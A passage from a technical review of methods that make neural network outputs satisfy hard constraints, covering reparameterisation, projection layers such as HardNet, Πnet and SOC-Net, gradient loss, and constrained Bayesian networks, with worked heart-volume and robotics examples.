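Rules that link many outputs often have no such simple formula. If the rules are linear and the feasible set is bounded, the set is a convex polytope, a shape with flat sides and no dents, such as a triangle or a pyramid. Every point of a polytope is a weighted average of its corners. ConstraintNet, the network of Brosowsky and colleagues, therefore uses the softmax to produce positive weights that add up to 1 and returns

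y = w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + wₘvₘ

where v₁ to vₘ are the corners.

With an upper limit of 400 mL on EDV, the permitted pairs (EDV, ESV) form a triangle with corners (0, 0), (400, 0) and (400, 400). Weighting these corners by 0.60, 0.25 and 0.15 gives an EDV of 160 mL and an ESV of 60 mL.

ConstraintNet also feeds a description of the corners into the backbone network, which the network needs to adjust the weights. Suppose the task is to find the nose in a photograph, and the feasible set is a triangle drawn around it. If someone moved the triangle but the weights stayed the same, the prediction would move even though the nose had not. Brosowsky and colleagues therefore trained the backbone with many randomly drawn shapes, all of which contained the right answer.

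In a test on face photographs, ConstraintNet had a mean squared error of 9.7, against 17.4 for the same network without constraints, and its predictions took only about 2% longer. Part of the improvement probably came from the boxes around the faces, which contained information about the true positions that the unconstrained network did not receive. The paper also applies the method to a controller for a car that follows another car.

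Developers need to know every corner of the allowed region in advance, and there may be far too many. A box in 20 dimensions has over a million. Independent limits avoid this problem because each output can have its own interval, but rules that link many outputs can't be separated this way. In a path-planning test by Tordesillas and colleagues, a corner-based method needed 197 times as many adjustable values as RAYEN and was at least 15 times slower, though its paths were about equally good.

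A non-convex set has to be divided into convex pieces, such as triangles. Brosowsky and colleagues suggest predicting one output inside each piece, along with the probability that the piece contains the right answer.

RAYEN avoids corners by starting from a point p inside the feasible set. The backbone predicts a step v, and the layer shortens the step if it would cross a limit:

y = p + min(1, t) × v

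Here t is the smallest multiple of v that reaches a limit, counting only the limits that the step moves towards. For a linear limit a·y ≤ b, the multiple is (b − a·p)/(a·v).

Suppose p is an EDV of 200 mL and an ESV of 100 mL, and the network predicts a step of −50 mL for EDV and +150 mL for ESV. The full step would give an EDV of 150 mL and an ESV of 250 mL. At p, EDV is 100 mL above ESV, and the full step would reduce that gap by 200 mL, so t is 0.5. Half the step gives 175 mL for both volumes. This output is feasible but still badly wrong, because it implies that the heart pumps no blood.

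The method needs a convex set, a formula for each limit and an interior point. RAYEN finds the interior point once, before training, by searching for one with room on every side. It handles linear equalities by allowing only steps that keep them true, and it accepts several kinds of curved limit. The interior point can become invalid if the set changes with the input. For example, a point with an EDV of 200 mL is infeasible for a small child whose EDV cannot exceed 35 mL, so developers need a way to find a new interior point for each patient. *A New Computationally Simple Approach for Implementing Neural Networks* (Konstantinov and Utkin, 2023) extends a similar ray method to rules that involve both inputs and outputs. Its layer predicts a direction and a separate number s, then moves a fraction σ(s) of the way to the limit in that direction.

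Tordesillas and colleagues also tested RAYEN on a four-legged robot. They limited the torque of each joint, two weighted sums of torques representing electrical current, and a sum of squared torques representing heat. Capping each torque separately can enforce only the single-joint limits, because the other limits involve several joints at once. Without RAYEN, the robot broke all four kinds of limit in simulation and in real trials, but with RAYEN it broke none.

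### Saturation

Reparameterisation can make a network hard to train near a limit, a problem called saturation. Training changes the weights in proportion to the gradient, which measures how much the loss changes when a raw number changes slightly. The slope of the sigmoid, σ(b) × (1 − σ(b)), is 0.25 at b = 0 but only 0.000045 at b = 10, where the curve is almost flat. A network whose raw output is far out on the flat part receives almost no correction, however wrong it is.

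Suppose a patient has a true ESV of 60 mL and an EDV of 120 mL, which the network predicts correctly. If b is 1, the predicted ESV is about 88 mL, and the gradient of the squared error with respect to b is about 1,300. If b is 10, the predicted ESV is almost 120 mL. The error is more than twice as large, but the gradient is only about 0.65, so the correction is about 2,000 times weaker.

Softmax saturates when one share is close to 1, and softplus saturates when its raw value is very negative, so their gradients become close to zero. In RAYEN, the gradient along the ray is exactly zero once a step crosses a limit, because lengthening the step no longer changes the output.

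Developers can reduce the risk by starting training away from the flat parts. For example, they can set the last layer to initially predict average volumes of 94 mL for EDV and 46 mL for ESV. This requires a b of about −0.04 and, if volumes are measured in hundreds of millilitres, an a of about 0.44. Developers can also add a small penalty on very large raw numbers, although this pulls predictions away from the limits even when the true value is at a limit.

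Another remedy is to change the loss. If r is the recorded ratio ESV/EDV, developers can use the cross-entropy loss:

−r ln σ(b) − (1 − r) ln(1 − σ(b))

Its gradient with respect to b is σ(b) − r. For the patient above, r is 0.5, so the gradient is about 0.23 at b = 1 and 0.50 at b = 10, which means the worse prediction now receives the stronger correction.

Developers can widen the interval when a physical limit is approximate. Setting the upper limit for a shoulder angle at 200 degrees instead of 180 keeps real angles off the flattest part of the sigmoid, but it allows some impossible angles. Widening does not work for a limit that holds by definition, such as ESV ≤ EDV.

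For ray methods, Schneider and Kuhn (2026), in *Soft-Radial Projection for Constrained End-to-End Learning*, replace the abrupt stop at the limit with a gradual one. If q is the point where the ordinary ray method would end, their layer returns

y = p + r × (q − p)

where r is now a factor below 1 that rises with the length of the step. A longer step always moves the output slightly, so the gradient along the ray does not drop to zero at the limit. It still becomes small for very long steps, and the output never quite reaches the limit. If the network's longest steps give an r of 0.99, its outputs stop 1% short. This matters when the best answer is exactly on the limit, as it may be for a motor that should run at full torque.

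### Building in the direction of a response

Developers can also guarantee that an output never falls when an input rises. They do this by restricting the signs of the network's weights. Consider a small network that predicts a drug concentration y from a dose d:

y = w₁φ(u₁d + c₁) + … + wₖφ(uₖd + cₖ)

Here φ is a function that never decreases, such as softplus. The slope of y with respect to d is the sum of the terms wⱼ × φ′(uⱼd + cⱼ) × uⱼ, where φ′ is the slope of φ. If every w and u is zero or positive, no term is negative, so a higher dose can never lower the prediction. The same argument works for any number of layers. Developers can keep a weight positive during training by setting it to the softplus of an unconstrained number.

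Other inputs, such as age, can keep unrestricted weights in the first layer if the response may rise or fall as they increase. The weights on the dose and all weights in later layers must stay non-negative. If the response should never rise as an input increases, developers reverse the sign of that input.

This guarantee covers every dose, including those between the grid points where a penalty is evaluated. But the restriction can exclude realistic responses. If φ is softplus, the predicted curve can only keep its slope or become steeper as the dose rises, so it cannot level off as many drug effects do. An S-shaped φ, such as the sigmoid, allows the curve to level off.

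The constraint's direction must also be right. In intensive care, patients with the lowest blood pressure often receive the highest doses of drugs that raise it, so a model without good information about severity may associate higher doses with lower pressure. Forcing it to predict higher pressure at higher doses may describe the drug's effect correctly but still make the forecasts worse.

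## Correcting an output by projection

Projection replaces an infeasible output with the nearest point of the feasible set and leaves feasible outputs unchanged, whereas reparameterisation reshapes every output. Projection takes one line of arithmetic for a single linear rule, but it can take hundreds of steps for curved or nonlinear rules. Some methods return an infeasible output if they stop too soon.

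### The nearest feasible point

Let y be the raw output of the backbone network. Its Euclidean projection onto C(x) is the point z in C(x) with the smallest value of

‖z − y‖ = √((z₁ − y₁)² + … + (zₙ − yₙ)²)

The correction size is the distance from the original output to the nearest allowed output. If the allowed outputs form a convex set that includes its boundary, there is exactly one nearest point, but a non-convex set may have several. For example, if a planned position is at the centre of a round obstacle, every point on the obstacle's edge is equally near.

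The formula gives one unit of every output equal weight, which suits two volumes in millilitres. But if one output is an angle in degrees and another is a distance in metres, switching from metres to centimetres changes which point is nearest. Developers should therefore scale the outputs first, so that a one-unit change in each matters about equally.

Now take one linear inequality, a·z ≤ b. If y already satisfies it, the projection is y itself. Otherwise the nearest point is on the boundary, where a·z = b. Moving at right angles to a doesn't change a·z and only adds length, so the shortest route runs straight along a. The answer therefore has the form z = y − ta, and substituting this into a·z = b gives

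t = (a·y − b) / ‖a‖²

One formula covers both cases:

P(y) = y − a × max(0, a·y − b) / ‖a‖²

With the heart volumes in the order (EDV, ESV), the rule ESV − EDV ≤ 0 has a = (−1, 1) and b = 0. For the raw prediction (120, 130), a·y is 10 and ‖a‖² is 2, so t is 5 and

P(120, 130) = (120, 130) − 5 × (−1, 1) = (125, 125)

The correction size is about 7.1 mL. The result is feasible, but it describes a heart that ejects no blood.

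The same thing happens to every reversed pair, because the nearest feasible point always has equal volumes. For the patient with true volumes of 150 and 125 mL, a model predicted 129.5 and 138.3 mL, and projection would change both to 133.9 mL. Each volume is now closer to the truth, but the ejection fraction is 0%, while the true value is 17%. A stricter rule, such as a minimum ejection fraction of 5%, would only move all these patients to 5%. A value exactly on a limit therefore suggests that the layer has corrected the output, and clinicians should not read it as a measurement.

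### Several linear rules at once

Correcting an output to satisfy one rule can make it break another. Suppose ESV must not exceed EDV, and a limit based on body size also caps EDV at 120 mL. Projecting (EDV, ESV) = (120, 130) onto the first rule gives (125, 125), which breaks the cap. Projecting that onto the cap gives (120, 125), which breaks the first rule again. Each round halves the excess of ESV over EDV, from 10 mL to 5 mL in the first, so it never reaches zero.

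HardNet, the constraint layer of Min and Azizan, handles such rules in a single step. It takes rules of the form

l(x) ≤ A(x)y ≤ u(x)

Each row of the matrix A turns the outputs into one limited quantity, such as ESV − EDV. An equality is a row whose lower and upper limits are the same. The layer returns

y + A⁺ × [max(0, l − Ay) − max(0, Ay − u)]

where A⁺ = Aᵀ(AAᵀ)⁻¹ is the pseudo-inverse of A. The square bracket lists how much each quantity has to change, which is zero for every rule that already holds. The pseudo-inverse then finds the smallest change in the outputs that produces exactly those changes. A violated quantity ends up on its limit and every other quantity stays where it was, so repairing one rule cannot break another.

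In the example, the layer must lower ESV − EDV by 10 mL while keeping EDV at 120 mL. The only way to do both is to lower ESV by 10 mL, which gives (120, 120) at once.

This correction is not always the nearest feasible point. If the cap on EDV is 400 mL, the nearest point is (125, 125), but HardNet returns (120, 120) because it holds EDV fixed even when the cap leaves room to raise it. For a patient with true volumes of 130 and 128 mL, the nearest point is closer to the truth than the raw prediction, and HardNet's correction is further from it than either.

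### When the rules outnumber the outputs

HardNet's guarantee depends on two assumptions that must hold for every input. The first is that some output satisfies all the rules. The second is that A has full row rank, meaning that no row is a linear combination of the others, so A can't have more rows than the network has outputs.

Even the rules for the two heart volumes can break this limit. ESV ≥ 0, ESV ≤ EDV and EDV ≤ 400 need three rows for two outputs, so AAᵀ has no inverse. If the software uses a general pseudo-inverse instead, it computes the best compromise between the three rows, which may not satisfy them all. For example, it changes an EDV of 120 mL and an ESV of 130 mL to about 123.3 mL and 126.7 mL, so ESV still exceeds EDV by about 3.3 mL.

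Rows that are almost parallel cause a different problem. Suppose a mobile robot must limit its speed towards each of two people who are 5 degrees apart as seen from the robot. If its command breaks only the first limit, HardNet has to slow the robot towards the first person without changing its speed towards the second. The required change is about 11 times as large as the violation and mostly sideways, so the new command is feasible but may make the robot swerve violently.

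*CAffNet* (Zhao, Lee and colleagues, 2026) removes the rank assumption. Its layer goes through combinations of rules and finds a point where each combination holds exactly. It then discards every point that breaks another rule and keeps the one nearest to the raw output. With three rules and two outputs, there are six combinations. For the raw output (120, 130), the surviving candidates include (120, 0), (400, 130) and (125, 125), and (125, 125) is the nearest. A second network can also move the candidates along an edge of the feasible set if a point further along serves the task better.

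The number of combinations can grow exponentially with the number of rules. Zhao and colleagues compared the methods on an optimisation task with five outputs, five inequalities and three equalities, which is too many rules for HardNet. HardNet's outputs broke almost every equality, while CAffNet's broke no rules. CAffNet took about 1,300 ms for 1,000 test inputs, compared with under 2 ms for HardNet, about 710 ms for a reduced version of CAffNet that tries fewer combinations, and about 25,700 ms for a conventional solver. CAffNet's output can also jump when two candidates are equally near, which may be a problem for a robot's motors.

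### Whether the layer limits what a network can learn

Feasibility alone does not make a layer useful, since a layer could guarantee it by returning the same safe output every time. Min and Azizan prove that if the backbone networks can approximate every function in some broad class as closely as one likes, then the same networks with HardNet's layer attached can do the same for every function in that class that obeys the rules. The proof shows that the error after correction is at most a fixed multiple of the error before it, so a backbone that comes close enough to the target still comes close after the correction.

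Besides the two assumptions above, the theorem requires that the inputs lie in a bounded range and that the rules' coefficients change continuously with the input. It establishes that suitable weights exist, but doesn't guarantee that training will find them, or that a network of practical size and a realistic amount of data will be enough. It covers only targets that obey the rules.

### HardNet against penalties and DC3

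Min and Azizan compared HardNet with an unconstrained network, a network trained with a penalty, and DC3, which Donti, Rolnick and Kolter published in 2021. In DC3, the network predicts only some of the outputs, and a layer calculates the rest from the equality constraints. The layer then takes a fixed number of small steps that reduce any violations of the inequality constraints while keeping the equalities true.

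In the first stage, the choice of which outputs to calculate may not work for every input. Min and Azizan give the example x·y₁ + (x − 1)·y₂ = 1, which determines only y₂ at x = 0 and only y₁ at x = 1. In the second stage, the steps for the inequalities may end before the output is feasible, and how far they get depends heavily on their size and number.

The comparison used three tasks. In the first, the networks learned a function of one variable from 50 examples, and their outputs had to stay out of forbidden regions, including some outside the range of the examples. In the second, they had to minimise a score by choosing 100 outputs subject to 50 equality and 50 inequality constraints. In the third, they steered a simulated wheeled robot past two obstacles while minimising an objective function.

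| Method | Function: mean squared error | Function: largest violation | Optimisation: score | Robot: cost | Robot: largest violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | 1.85 | 3.16 | −27.43 (infeasible) | 422 | 158 |
| Penalty | 2.36 | 3.70 | −13.13 (infeasible) | 480 | 6.9 |
| DC3 | 1.15 | 2.31 | −12.57 | 480 | 6.9 |
| HardNet | 0.16 | 0 | −14.10 | 519 | 0 |

HardNet's lower error in the first task came partly from the forbidden regions, which carry information about the function where there were no examples. The optimisation result is stronger evidence for the layer, because HardNet and DC3 both satisfied the rules and HardNet came closer to the conventional solver's score of −14.28. The penalty network broke all 50 equalities, though by small amounts.

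In the robot task, full compliance with the rule raised the cost by 8% compared with the penalty network. The rule is stricter than avoiding obstacles, and the penalty network and DC3 did avoid the obstacles in the example paths that Min and Azizan show. A conventional controller that corrects each command separately also followed the rule, but its cost was 948.

HardNet was slower than a plain network but faster than DC3. On the optimisation test set, HardNet took 6.7 ms, compared with 9.6 ms for DC3, 0.4 ms for the penalty network and 1,182 ms for the solver. Training took about 22 minutes for HardNet, about an hour for DC3 and just over a minute for the penalty network.

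### Splitting one hard projection into two easy ones

When there are many rules, or the limits are curved, a layer can approach the nearest point in repeated steps. *Πnet* (Grontas, Terpin and colleagues, 2025) describes such a layer for convex sets that may change with the input. The layer adds one number for each inequality. For the heart volumes, this number is d, and the point (EDV, ESV, d) must lie both on the plane d = ESV − EDV and in the box d ≤ 0. Projecting onto either one alone is easy, because the plane takes a matrix multiplication and the box only requires setting d to zero if it is positive.

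The layer keeps a working point s and repeats three operations:

1. It projects s onto the plane, which gives a point z.
2. It calculates 2z − s, which overshoots the plane. It pulls the two volumes back towards the raw output and cuts d off at zero, which gives a point t.
3. It adds t − z to s.

After the last pass, the layer returns the two volumes in z. The steps below work through the example with simple settings, starting at the raw prediction.

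| Pass | EDV (mL) | ESV (mL) | ESV − EDV (mL) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 120.0 | 130.0 | 10.0 |
| 2 | 123.3 | 126.7 | 3.3 |
| 3 | 124.4 | 125.6 | 1.1 |
| 4 | 124.8 | 125.2 | 0.4 |
| Limit | 125.0 | 125.0 | 0 |

Stopping early therefore returns an infeasible output. Any equalities between the outputs are part of the plane, so they hold after every pass, but the inequalities hold exactly only in the limit. Developers can compensate by adding a margin to the inequalities. If the layer requires ESV to be at least 0.5 mL below EDV, the fourth pass already satisfies the original rule. A raw output further from the feasible set would need more passes, so a margin with a fixed number of passes works only if the raw violations have a known maximum.

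Grontas and colleagues tested Πnet and DC3 on problems with up to 1,000 outputs, 500 equalities and 500 inequalities. On the largest, DC3 failed to train with its standard settings. It trained after the researchers adjusted its step size, but its violations were still too large for practical use. Πnet kept violations below 0.001 and came within 5% of the best score on the vast majority of test problems. DC3 was slightly faster per prediction. When a general-purpose solver replaced the splitting steps, training took about 14 hours on the large problems. Grontas and colleagues attribute Πnet's much shorter training to its splitting steps, which exploit the structure of projection problems, and to software written specially for them.

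### Curved limits

Many physical limits concern the combined size of several outputs. A robot's fingertip, for example, holds an object without slipping if the sideways force is small enough compared with the force pressing inwards:

√(f₁² + f₂²) ≤ μf₃

Here f₁ and f₂ are the two sideways components, f₃ is the inward force and μ is the coefficient of friction. The permitted forces form a cone. Such a rule is called a second-order cone constraint, and its general form is ‖Ay + b‖ ≤ c·y + d, where A, b, c and d may all depend on the input.

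Oh, Min and colleagues (2026), in *SOC-Net*, enforce these rules by first calculating both sides. Let q be the right-hand side of the rule and p the list of numbers whose length forms the left-hand side. The pair (q, p) has to satisfy ‖p‖ ≤ q, which describes the same standard cone whatever the original rule was. The nearest point of that cone has a simple formula with three cases:

- If ‖p‖ ≤ q, the rule holds and nothing changes.
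- If ‖p‖ ≤ −q, the nearest point is the tip of the cone, where both sides are zero.
- Otherwise, both sides become (q + ‖p‖)/2, and p keeps its direction.

The layer then converts the result back into outputs. Suppose μ is 0.5 and the network outputs an inward force of 10 N and a sideways force of 9 N. The right-hand side is 5 and the left-hand side is 9, so the layer sets both to 7. The sideways force falls to 7 N and the inward force rises to 14 N, since 0.5 × 14 = 7. The layer minimises the change in the two sides of the rule because that has a formula. As with HardNet, the result isn't the nearest point in the original units, which would be 5.8 N sideways and 11.6 N inwards.

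Sometimes a rule involves more numbers than there are outputs. For example, a limit on three acceleration commands may need one number for the right-hand side and three for the left, but most sets of four numbers don't correspond to any command. The layer therefore has to find the nearest point among those that some command can produce. These points form a slice through the cone, shaped like an ellipsoid, a paraboloid or a hyperboloid. Because the slice is symmetrical, finding the nearest point only requires solving one equation with one unknown, however many outputs there are. The layer solves it by Newton's method, which improves a guess step by step. It then places the result on the edge of the slice, so stopping early makes the correction less accurate but the output still satisfies the rule.

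Oh and colleagues prove that SOC-Net, like HardNet, can still approximate any continuous function that obeys the rules if the feasible set changes smoothly enough with the input. They also calculate how much the correction can enlarge an error. This factor depends on how unevenly the rules scale the outputs, and is 2 for a fingertip with μ = 0.5.

The main restriction is that the rules must be separable, so that correcting one never limits the correction of another. Friction rules at four fingertips are separable because each involves its own three forces. A friction rule and a cap on the total force at the same fingertip are not separable, because both involve the same three forces.

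In a simulated flight test, SOC-Net took 1.03 ms per batch of predictions, compared with 3.2 ms for Πnet with 100 passes and 21.6 ms for a layer that calls a conventional solver. Πnet's predictions broke the rule in 68% of the runs, although the largest violation was only about 0.006. Oh and colleagues also report that SOC-Net was more than 10,000 times faster than solvers on a grasping task, but they ran the solvers on a single processor core and the network on a graphics card, and the solvers found much better answers.

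### Nonlinear rules

For a general nonlinear rule, a layer can replace the rule with a straight-line approximation near the current output, project onto that, and repeat. Lastrucci and Schweidtmann (2025), in *ENFORCE*, apply this to equalities. For a single rule c(y) = 0, each step is

new y = y − g × c(y) / ‖g‖²

where g is the gradient of c, the list of its slopes with respect to each output.

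Suppose a motion model predicts the position of a wrist that must be 25 cm from an elbow fixed at the origin. The rule is y₁² + y₂² − 625 = 0. At the raw prediction, (24, 18), the wrist is 30 cm from the elbow, c(y) is 275 and g is (48, 36). The first step moves the wrist to about (20.3, 15.3), which gives a forearm of 25.42 cm. The second step gives 25.003 cm, and after the third the error is a few millionths of a millimetre.

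Stopping early leaves the forearm slightly too long, so ENFORCE keeps correcting the output until the violation is below a tolerance the developers choose. An accurate backbone needs fewer steps because its raw outputs start closer to the surface. One step is enough if the rule is linear in the outputs, even if it depends on the input in a complicated way. The method requires fewer equalities than outputs, and it also requires a usable gradient. If the raw prediction put the wrist exactly at the elbow, the formula would fail because the gradient would be zero. Lastrucci and Schweidtmann also point out that a curved surface can have several points where a line from the raw output meets it at right angles, and moving to one of them may take the prediction further from the truth.

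Min and Azizan, working with Andrea Goertzen and Kaveh Alim, extended HardNet to nonlinear inequalities and equalities together. Repeating HardNet's own step can fail on curved rules. The step holds every satisfied quantity fixed, so it can slide back and forth along one boundary without ever reaching the region where all the rules hold. The extended method, HardNet++, adds a small damping number ε to the calculation:

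new y = y − Jᵀ(JJᵀ + εI)⁻¹r

Here r lists the current violations, J contains the slopes of all the rules, and I is the identity matrix. Damping lets the satisfied quantities change a little. It also keeps the steps short enough for the straight-line approximation to be reasonable, and it allows more rules than outputs.

The drawback is that no step repairs a violation completely, even for a linear rule. With ε = 0.3, the 10 mL violation in the heart example falls to 1.3 mL, then 0.17 mL, then 0.02 mL. HardNet++ has a proof that the total violation shrinks by at least a fixed proportion in every step, as long as ε is large enough and the slopes do not vanish while a rule is still broken. The last condition fails at the centre of a round obstacle, where the slope is zero. Even when all the conditions hold, the violation reaches zero only in the limit, so stopping early can return an infeasible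 output.

HardNet++ ran for 500 steps in a test on path planning for a simulated vehicle, with 50 outputs and 80 rules. The quantity being minimized was on average 1.4% higher for its paths than for the best ones, compared with 14% higher for DC3 and 25% higher for a penalty method. HardNet++'s paths still had small violations, up to 0.058 for the equations of motion and 0.01 for the other limits. DC3 satisfied the equations of motion exactly, because it calculates some outputs from them, but it broke the other limits by up to 0.066.

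### Lost gradients

Projection has its own version of saturation. The Jacobian of a layer is a table of slopes that gives the change in each final output when each raw output changes slightly. For a violated linear rule, the formula for P(y) gives the Jacobian I − aaᵀ/‖a‖². With a = (−1, 1), this is

½ × [[1, 1], [1, 1]]

Raising either raw volume by 1 mL raises both final volumes by 0.5 mL. Training therefore cannot move the difference between an infeasible pair's final volumes away from zero.

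For the patient with true volumes of 150 and 125 mL, the layer corrects a raw prediction of (120, 130) to (125, 125). The gradient of the squared error with respect to the final volumes is (−50, 0), so the loss would fall if EDV alone increased. But passing back through the Jacobian changes the gradient to (−25, −25), so training raises both raw volumes equally until the raw pair is (132.5, 142.5) and the final pair is (137.5, 137.5). The gradient with respect to the raw volumes is then zero, although both final volumes are wrong by 12.5 mL and the ejection fraction is still 0%. In practice, other patients' data also change the shared weights and may correct the order of the raw volumes, but this patient's record does not help to correct it.

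HardNet's layer also loses gradients. If it holds EDV fixed and lowers ESV to match, the raw ESV doesn't affect the output, so it receives no training signal.

One remedy is to add a penalty on the raw output before it is corrected. A penalty proportional to the violation pushes the raw volumes towards the right order with constant strength until the pair is feasible. The layer then changes nothing, and the ordinary gradient returns. Aebersold, Massoudi and Fuge (2026) build their whole training method on this idea in *Only Project Once*. During training, they apply a single projection step, do not pass gradients through it, and raise the penalty on any rule still violated after the step. In use, the model takes up to ten projection steps. On a power-grid problem, their method trained 2.5 times faster than DC3.

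Training an ordinary network and adding the projection afterwards is one way to try to avoid the problem, but it worked poorly in two studies. Aebersold and colleagues applied the same projection steps to a network trained only with penalties. Its outputs were almost always feasible but scored much worse on the tasks, because training had not accounted for where the projection would move them. When Zhao and colleagues added their layer after training, their simulated robot got stuck near an obstacle and never reached its goal.

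The soft-radial layer of Schneider and Kuhn changes the correction itself. It follows the line from an interior point toward the raw output and stops just short of the limit. If the interior point is (200, 100), where EDV exceeds ESV by 100 mL, the line to a raw output of (120, 130) meets the limit at about (127.3, 127.3). A layer that goes 95% of the way to the limit returns (130.9, 125.9), where EDV exceeds ESV by 5 mL. That percentage depends on how far the raw output is from the interior point, so training can widen the difference by moving the raw output closer to that point. Schneider and Kuhn prove that no two raw outputs give the same final output and that the Jacobian is invertible wherever it exists, so no direction loses its gradient entirely.

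The remedy has three drawbacks. Unlike projection, the layer moves raw outputs even when they are already feasible. Like RAYEN, it needs an interior point for every input. Its outputs also stop short of every limit, though Schneider and Kuhn show that when the best answer is on a limit, the extra loss is at most proportional to the remaining distance.

### Choosing a mechanism

Developers should use the simplest mechanism that enforces all the rules. If a formula can always produce a valid output, as with the two heart volumes, reparameterisation avoids the cluster of predictions that projection can create at an ejection fraction of zero. Projection is more useful when rules link many outputs or change with the input. For a non-convex set, such as the paths around an obstacle, developers can first choose a convex part, such as the paths to the obstacle's left, and project onto that.

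An iterative method may be guaranteed to satisfy the constraints only in the limit, so its output needs to be checked after the last step. The times below come from different tasks and computers, and most are for batches of inputs on graphics cards. Dividing a batch's time by its number of inputs would underestimate how long one prediction takes on a robot.

| Type of constraint | Mechanism | Guarantee | Assumptions | Cost per prediction |
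|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate ranges, a fixed order, or shares of a total | Reparameterisation | Every output | Limits known for each input | A few operations |
| One linear inequality | Closed-form projection | Every output | At least one non-zero coefficient | A few operations |
| Linear rules, no more rows than outputs | HardNet | Every output | Compatible rules; full row rank for every input | One matrix calculation; 0.9 ms for 401 inputs |
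| Linear rules that outnumber the outputs | CAffNet | Every output | Compatible rules; few enough to try combinations | 1,300 ms for 1,000 inputs with five outputs |
| Convex set with a known interior point | RAYEN or soft-radial layer | Every output | Interior point valid for each input | One ray calculation; 0.9 ms per batch for RAYEN |
| Many convex rules that change with the input | Πnet | Equalities after any pass; inequalities only in the limit | Some output satisfies the inequalities with room to spare | 3.2 ms per batch for 100 passes |
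| Second-order cones | SOC-Net | Every output, even after an early stop | Compatible and separable rules | 1.0 ms per batch |
| Nonlinear equalities | ENFORCE | Within a chosen tolerance, if the steps converge | Smooth rules; fewer equalities than outputs | One matrix calculation per step |
| Nonlinear equalities and inequalities | HardNet++ | Only in the limit | Smooth rules; slopes that do not vanish while a rule is broken | One matrix calculation per step; 500 steps in the path-planning test |
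| Rules that may be wrong | Penalty | None | Violation can be calculated during training | Nothing extra |

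## Constraining a predicted distribution

Many models output a measure of uncertainty along with their best estimate. Such a model might return a probability distribution over shoulder angles rather than a single angle. Even if the average of this distribution is constrained to be feasible, the distribution can still assign probability to impossible angles.

### Feasible averages with infeasible tails

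Suppose a motion model predicts a shoulder angle as a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a mean of 176 degrees and a standard deviation of 4. The limit of 180 degrees is one standard deviation above the mean, so the model gives a 16% probability to angles beyond it. If a robot uses 100 arm positions drawn from this forecast to plan its movements, about 16 of them will be impossible. Similarly, a predicted ejection fraction with a mean of 10% and a standard deviation of 8 points has a 90% interval from about −3% to 23%, which includes impossible negative values.

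When the feasible set is not convex, as with paths around an obstacle, every sampled path may be feasible while their average is not. Developers therefore need to constrain whatever the rest of the system uses, which may be the mean, an interval or individual samples.

### Bayesian neural networks

An ordinary network has one value for each weight. A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over the weights, so it represents many possible networks at once. The distribution before training is the prior, p(w). Training combines it with the likelihood, p(D | w), which measures how probable the training data D are if the weights are w. The result is the posterior:

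p(w | D) ∝ p(w) × p(D | w)

For a new input, the posterior predictive distribution averages the predictions of all these networks, weighted by their posterior probabilities. Nobody can calculate this average exactly for a neural network, so software samples a limited number of networks and averages their predictions. These predictions are usually similar where training data are plentiful, which gives a narrow distribution, and differ more where data are sparse.

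The usual prior draws each weight independently from a normal distribution centered on zero. An expert who knows that a shoulder stops at 180 degrees cannot express this limit in such a prior, because no one can tell which combinations of thousands of weights keep the output below 180 degrees.

### Adding a rule to the prior

The output-constrained Bayesian neural network, which Yang and colleagues introduced in 2019, solves this problem by scoring a network's outputs instead of its weights. Its prior is

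p_C(w) = p(w) × g(w)

The factor g(w) is large if the network with weights w obeys the rule and small if it doesn't. To calculate it, the software samples inputs from the region where the rule applies, runs the network on them, scores each output and combines the scores. As with a penalty, this doesn't require knowing the right answers for the sampled inputs.

The score depends on the type of constraint. A positive constraint states which outputs are allowed. If an expert knows the right value for some inputs, the score can be a normal distribution centred on that value, or a mixture of several if there is more than one candidate. For a choice between classes, the score is a Dirichlet distribution, which favours networks that give most of their probability to the allowed classes. A negative constraint states which outputs are forbidden, and its score is

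exp(−γ × v)

Here v is close to 0 outside the forbidden region and larger inside it, and γ sets the strictness.

Suppose two networks fit the training data equally well, but for an unusual arm position one predicts 178 degrees and the other 186. Without the rule, each has a posterior probability of 50%. If g is 1 for the first network and 0.01 for the second, the probabilities become 99% and 1%. Now suppose extra training records make the data 1,000 times more probable under the second network than under the first. The second network's weight rises from 0.01 to 10 while the first's stays at 1, so the second has a probability of 91% despite the rule.

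Taking logarithms turns the product of prior and likelihood into a sum, in which −ln g(w) acts like a penalty in a training loss, so the constraint is soft. Unlike training with an ordinary penalty, the method keeps many networks instead of one, so the constraint can change the model's uncertainty as well as its best estimate.

In one demonstration, Yang and colleagues allowed only outputs between 2.5 and 3 for a narrow range of inputs. The predicted distribution narrowed to fit these limits, and elsewhere it stayed about as wide as an ordinary Bayesian network's. In another demonstration, they forbade a box in the middle of the graph, and some of the sampled networks passed above it and others below.

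### Rejecting the remaining violations

Yang and colleagues (2020) measure compliance with a quantity ε. A model ε-satisfies a rule if it gives the allowed outputs a total probability of at least 1 − ε for every input the rule covers. The shoulder forecast above has 16% of its probability beyond the limit, so it fails for an ε of 0.05. A hard constraint requires an ε of 0. Developers cannot set ε in the prior and can only estimate it after training. An average violation rate over test inputs is a weaker measure, because it can be low even when a few inputs have very high rates.

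The constrained prior cannot guarantee an ε of 0. The software checks only a finite sample of inputs, and enough training data can outweigh the rule. Models that predict numbers also usually add normally distributed noise to each network's output, and a normal distribution gives some probability to every number. Setting g to exactly zero for every network that breaks the rule would work in theory, but Yang and colleagues found this numerically unstable, especially for gradient-based training methods.

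They recommend rejection sampling instead, which means drawing samples and discarding any that break the rule. They tested it on the example with the forbidden box, using 100 networks from each model. All 100 networks from the ordinary Bayesian model broke the rule and were discarded. Only 4% of the constrained model's networks broke it, even though the prior had used just five sampled inputs.

Rejection takes many more draws when a sample has to satisfy a rule at many points. If 18% of a model's sampled angles break a limit, it takes only about 1.2 draws on average to get one feasible angle. For a movement of 20 frames with independent violations at that rate, only about 2% of sampled movements would be feasible throughout, so it would take more than 50 draws on average to get one. Real violations tend to cluster, so the actual number should be lower, but it still rises with the length of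 the movement.

A network that passes the check at the tested inputs may still break the rule at others. To guarantee that it never uses an output that breaks the rule, the system has to check each output before using it. It also needs a maximum number of draws and a fallback in case every draw fails.

### Treatment decisions in intensive care

Yang and colleagues tested the method on hospital records in both papers. The task was to predict whether staff gave a patient with low blood pressure either intravenous fluid or a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure. The 2019 model's one rule was that patients with a mean arterial pressure below 65 must receive treatment. The researchers trained it once on all 298,000 records and once on the 125,000 left after removing every patient the rule covered.

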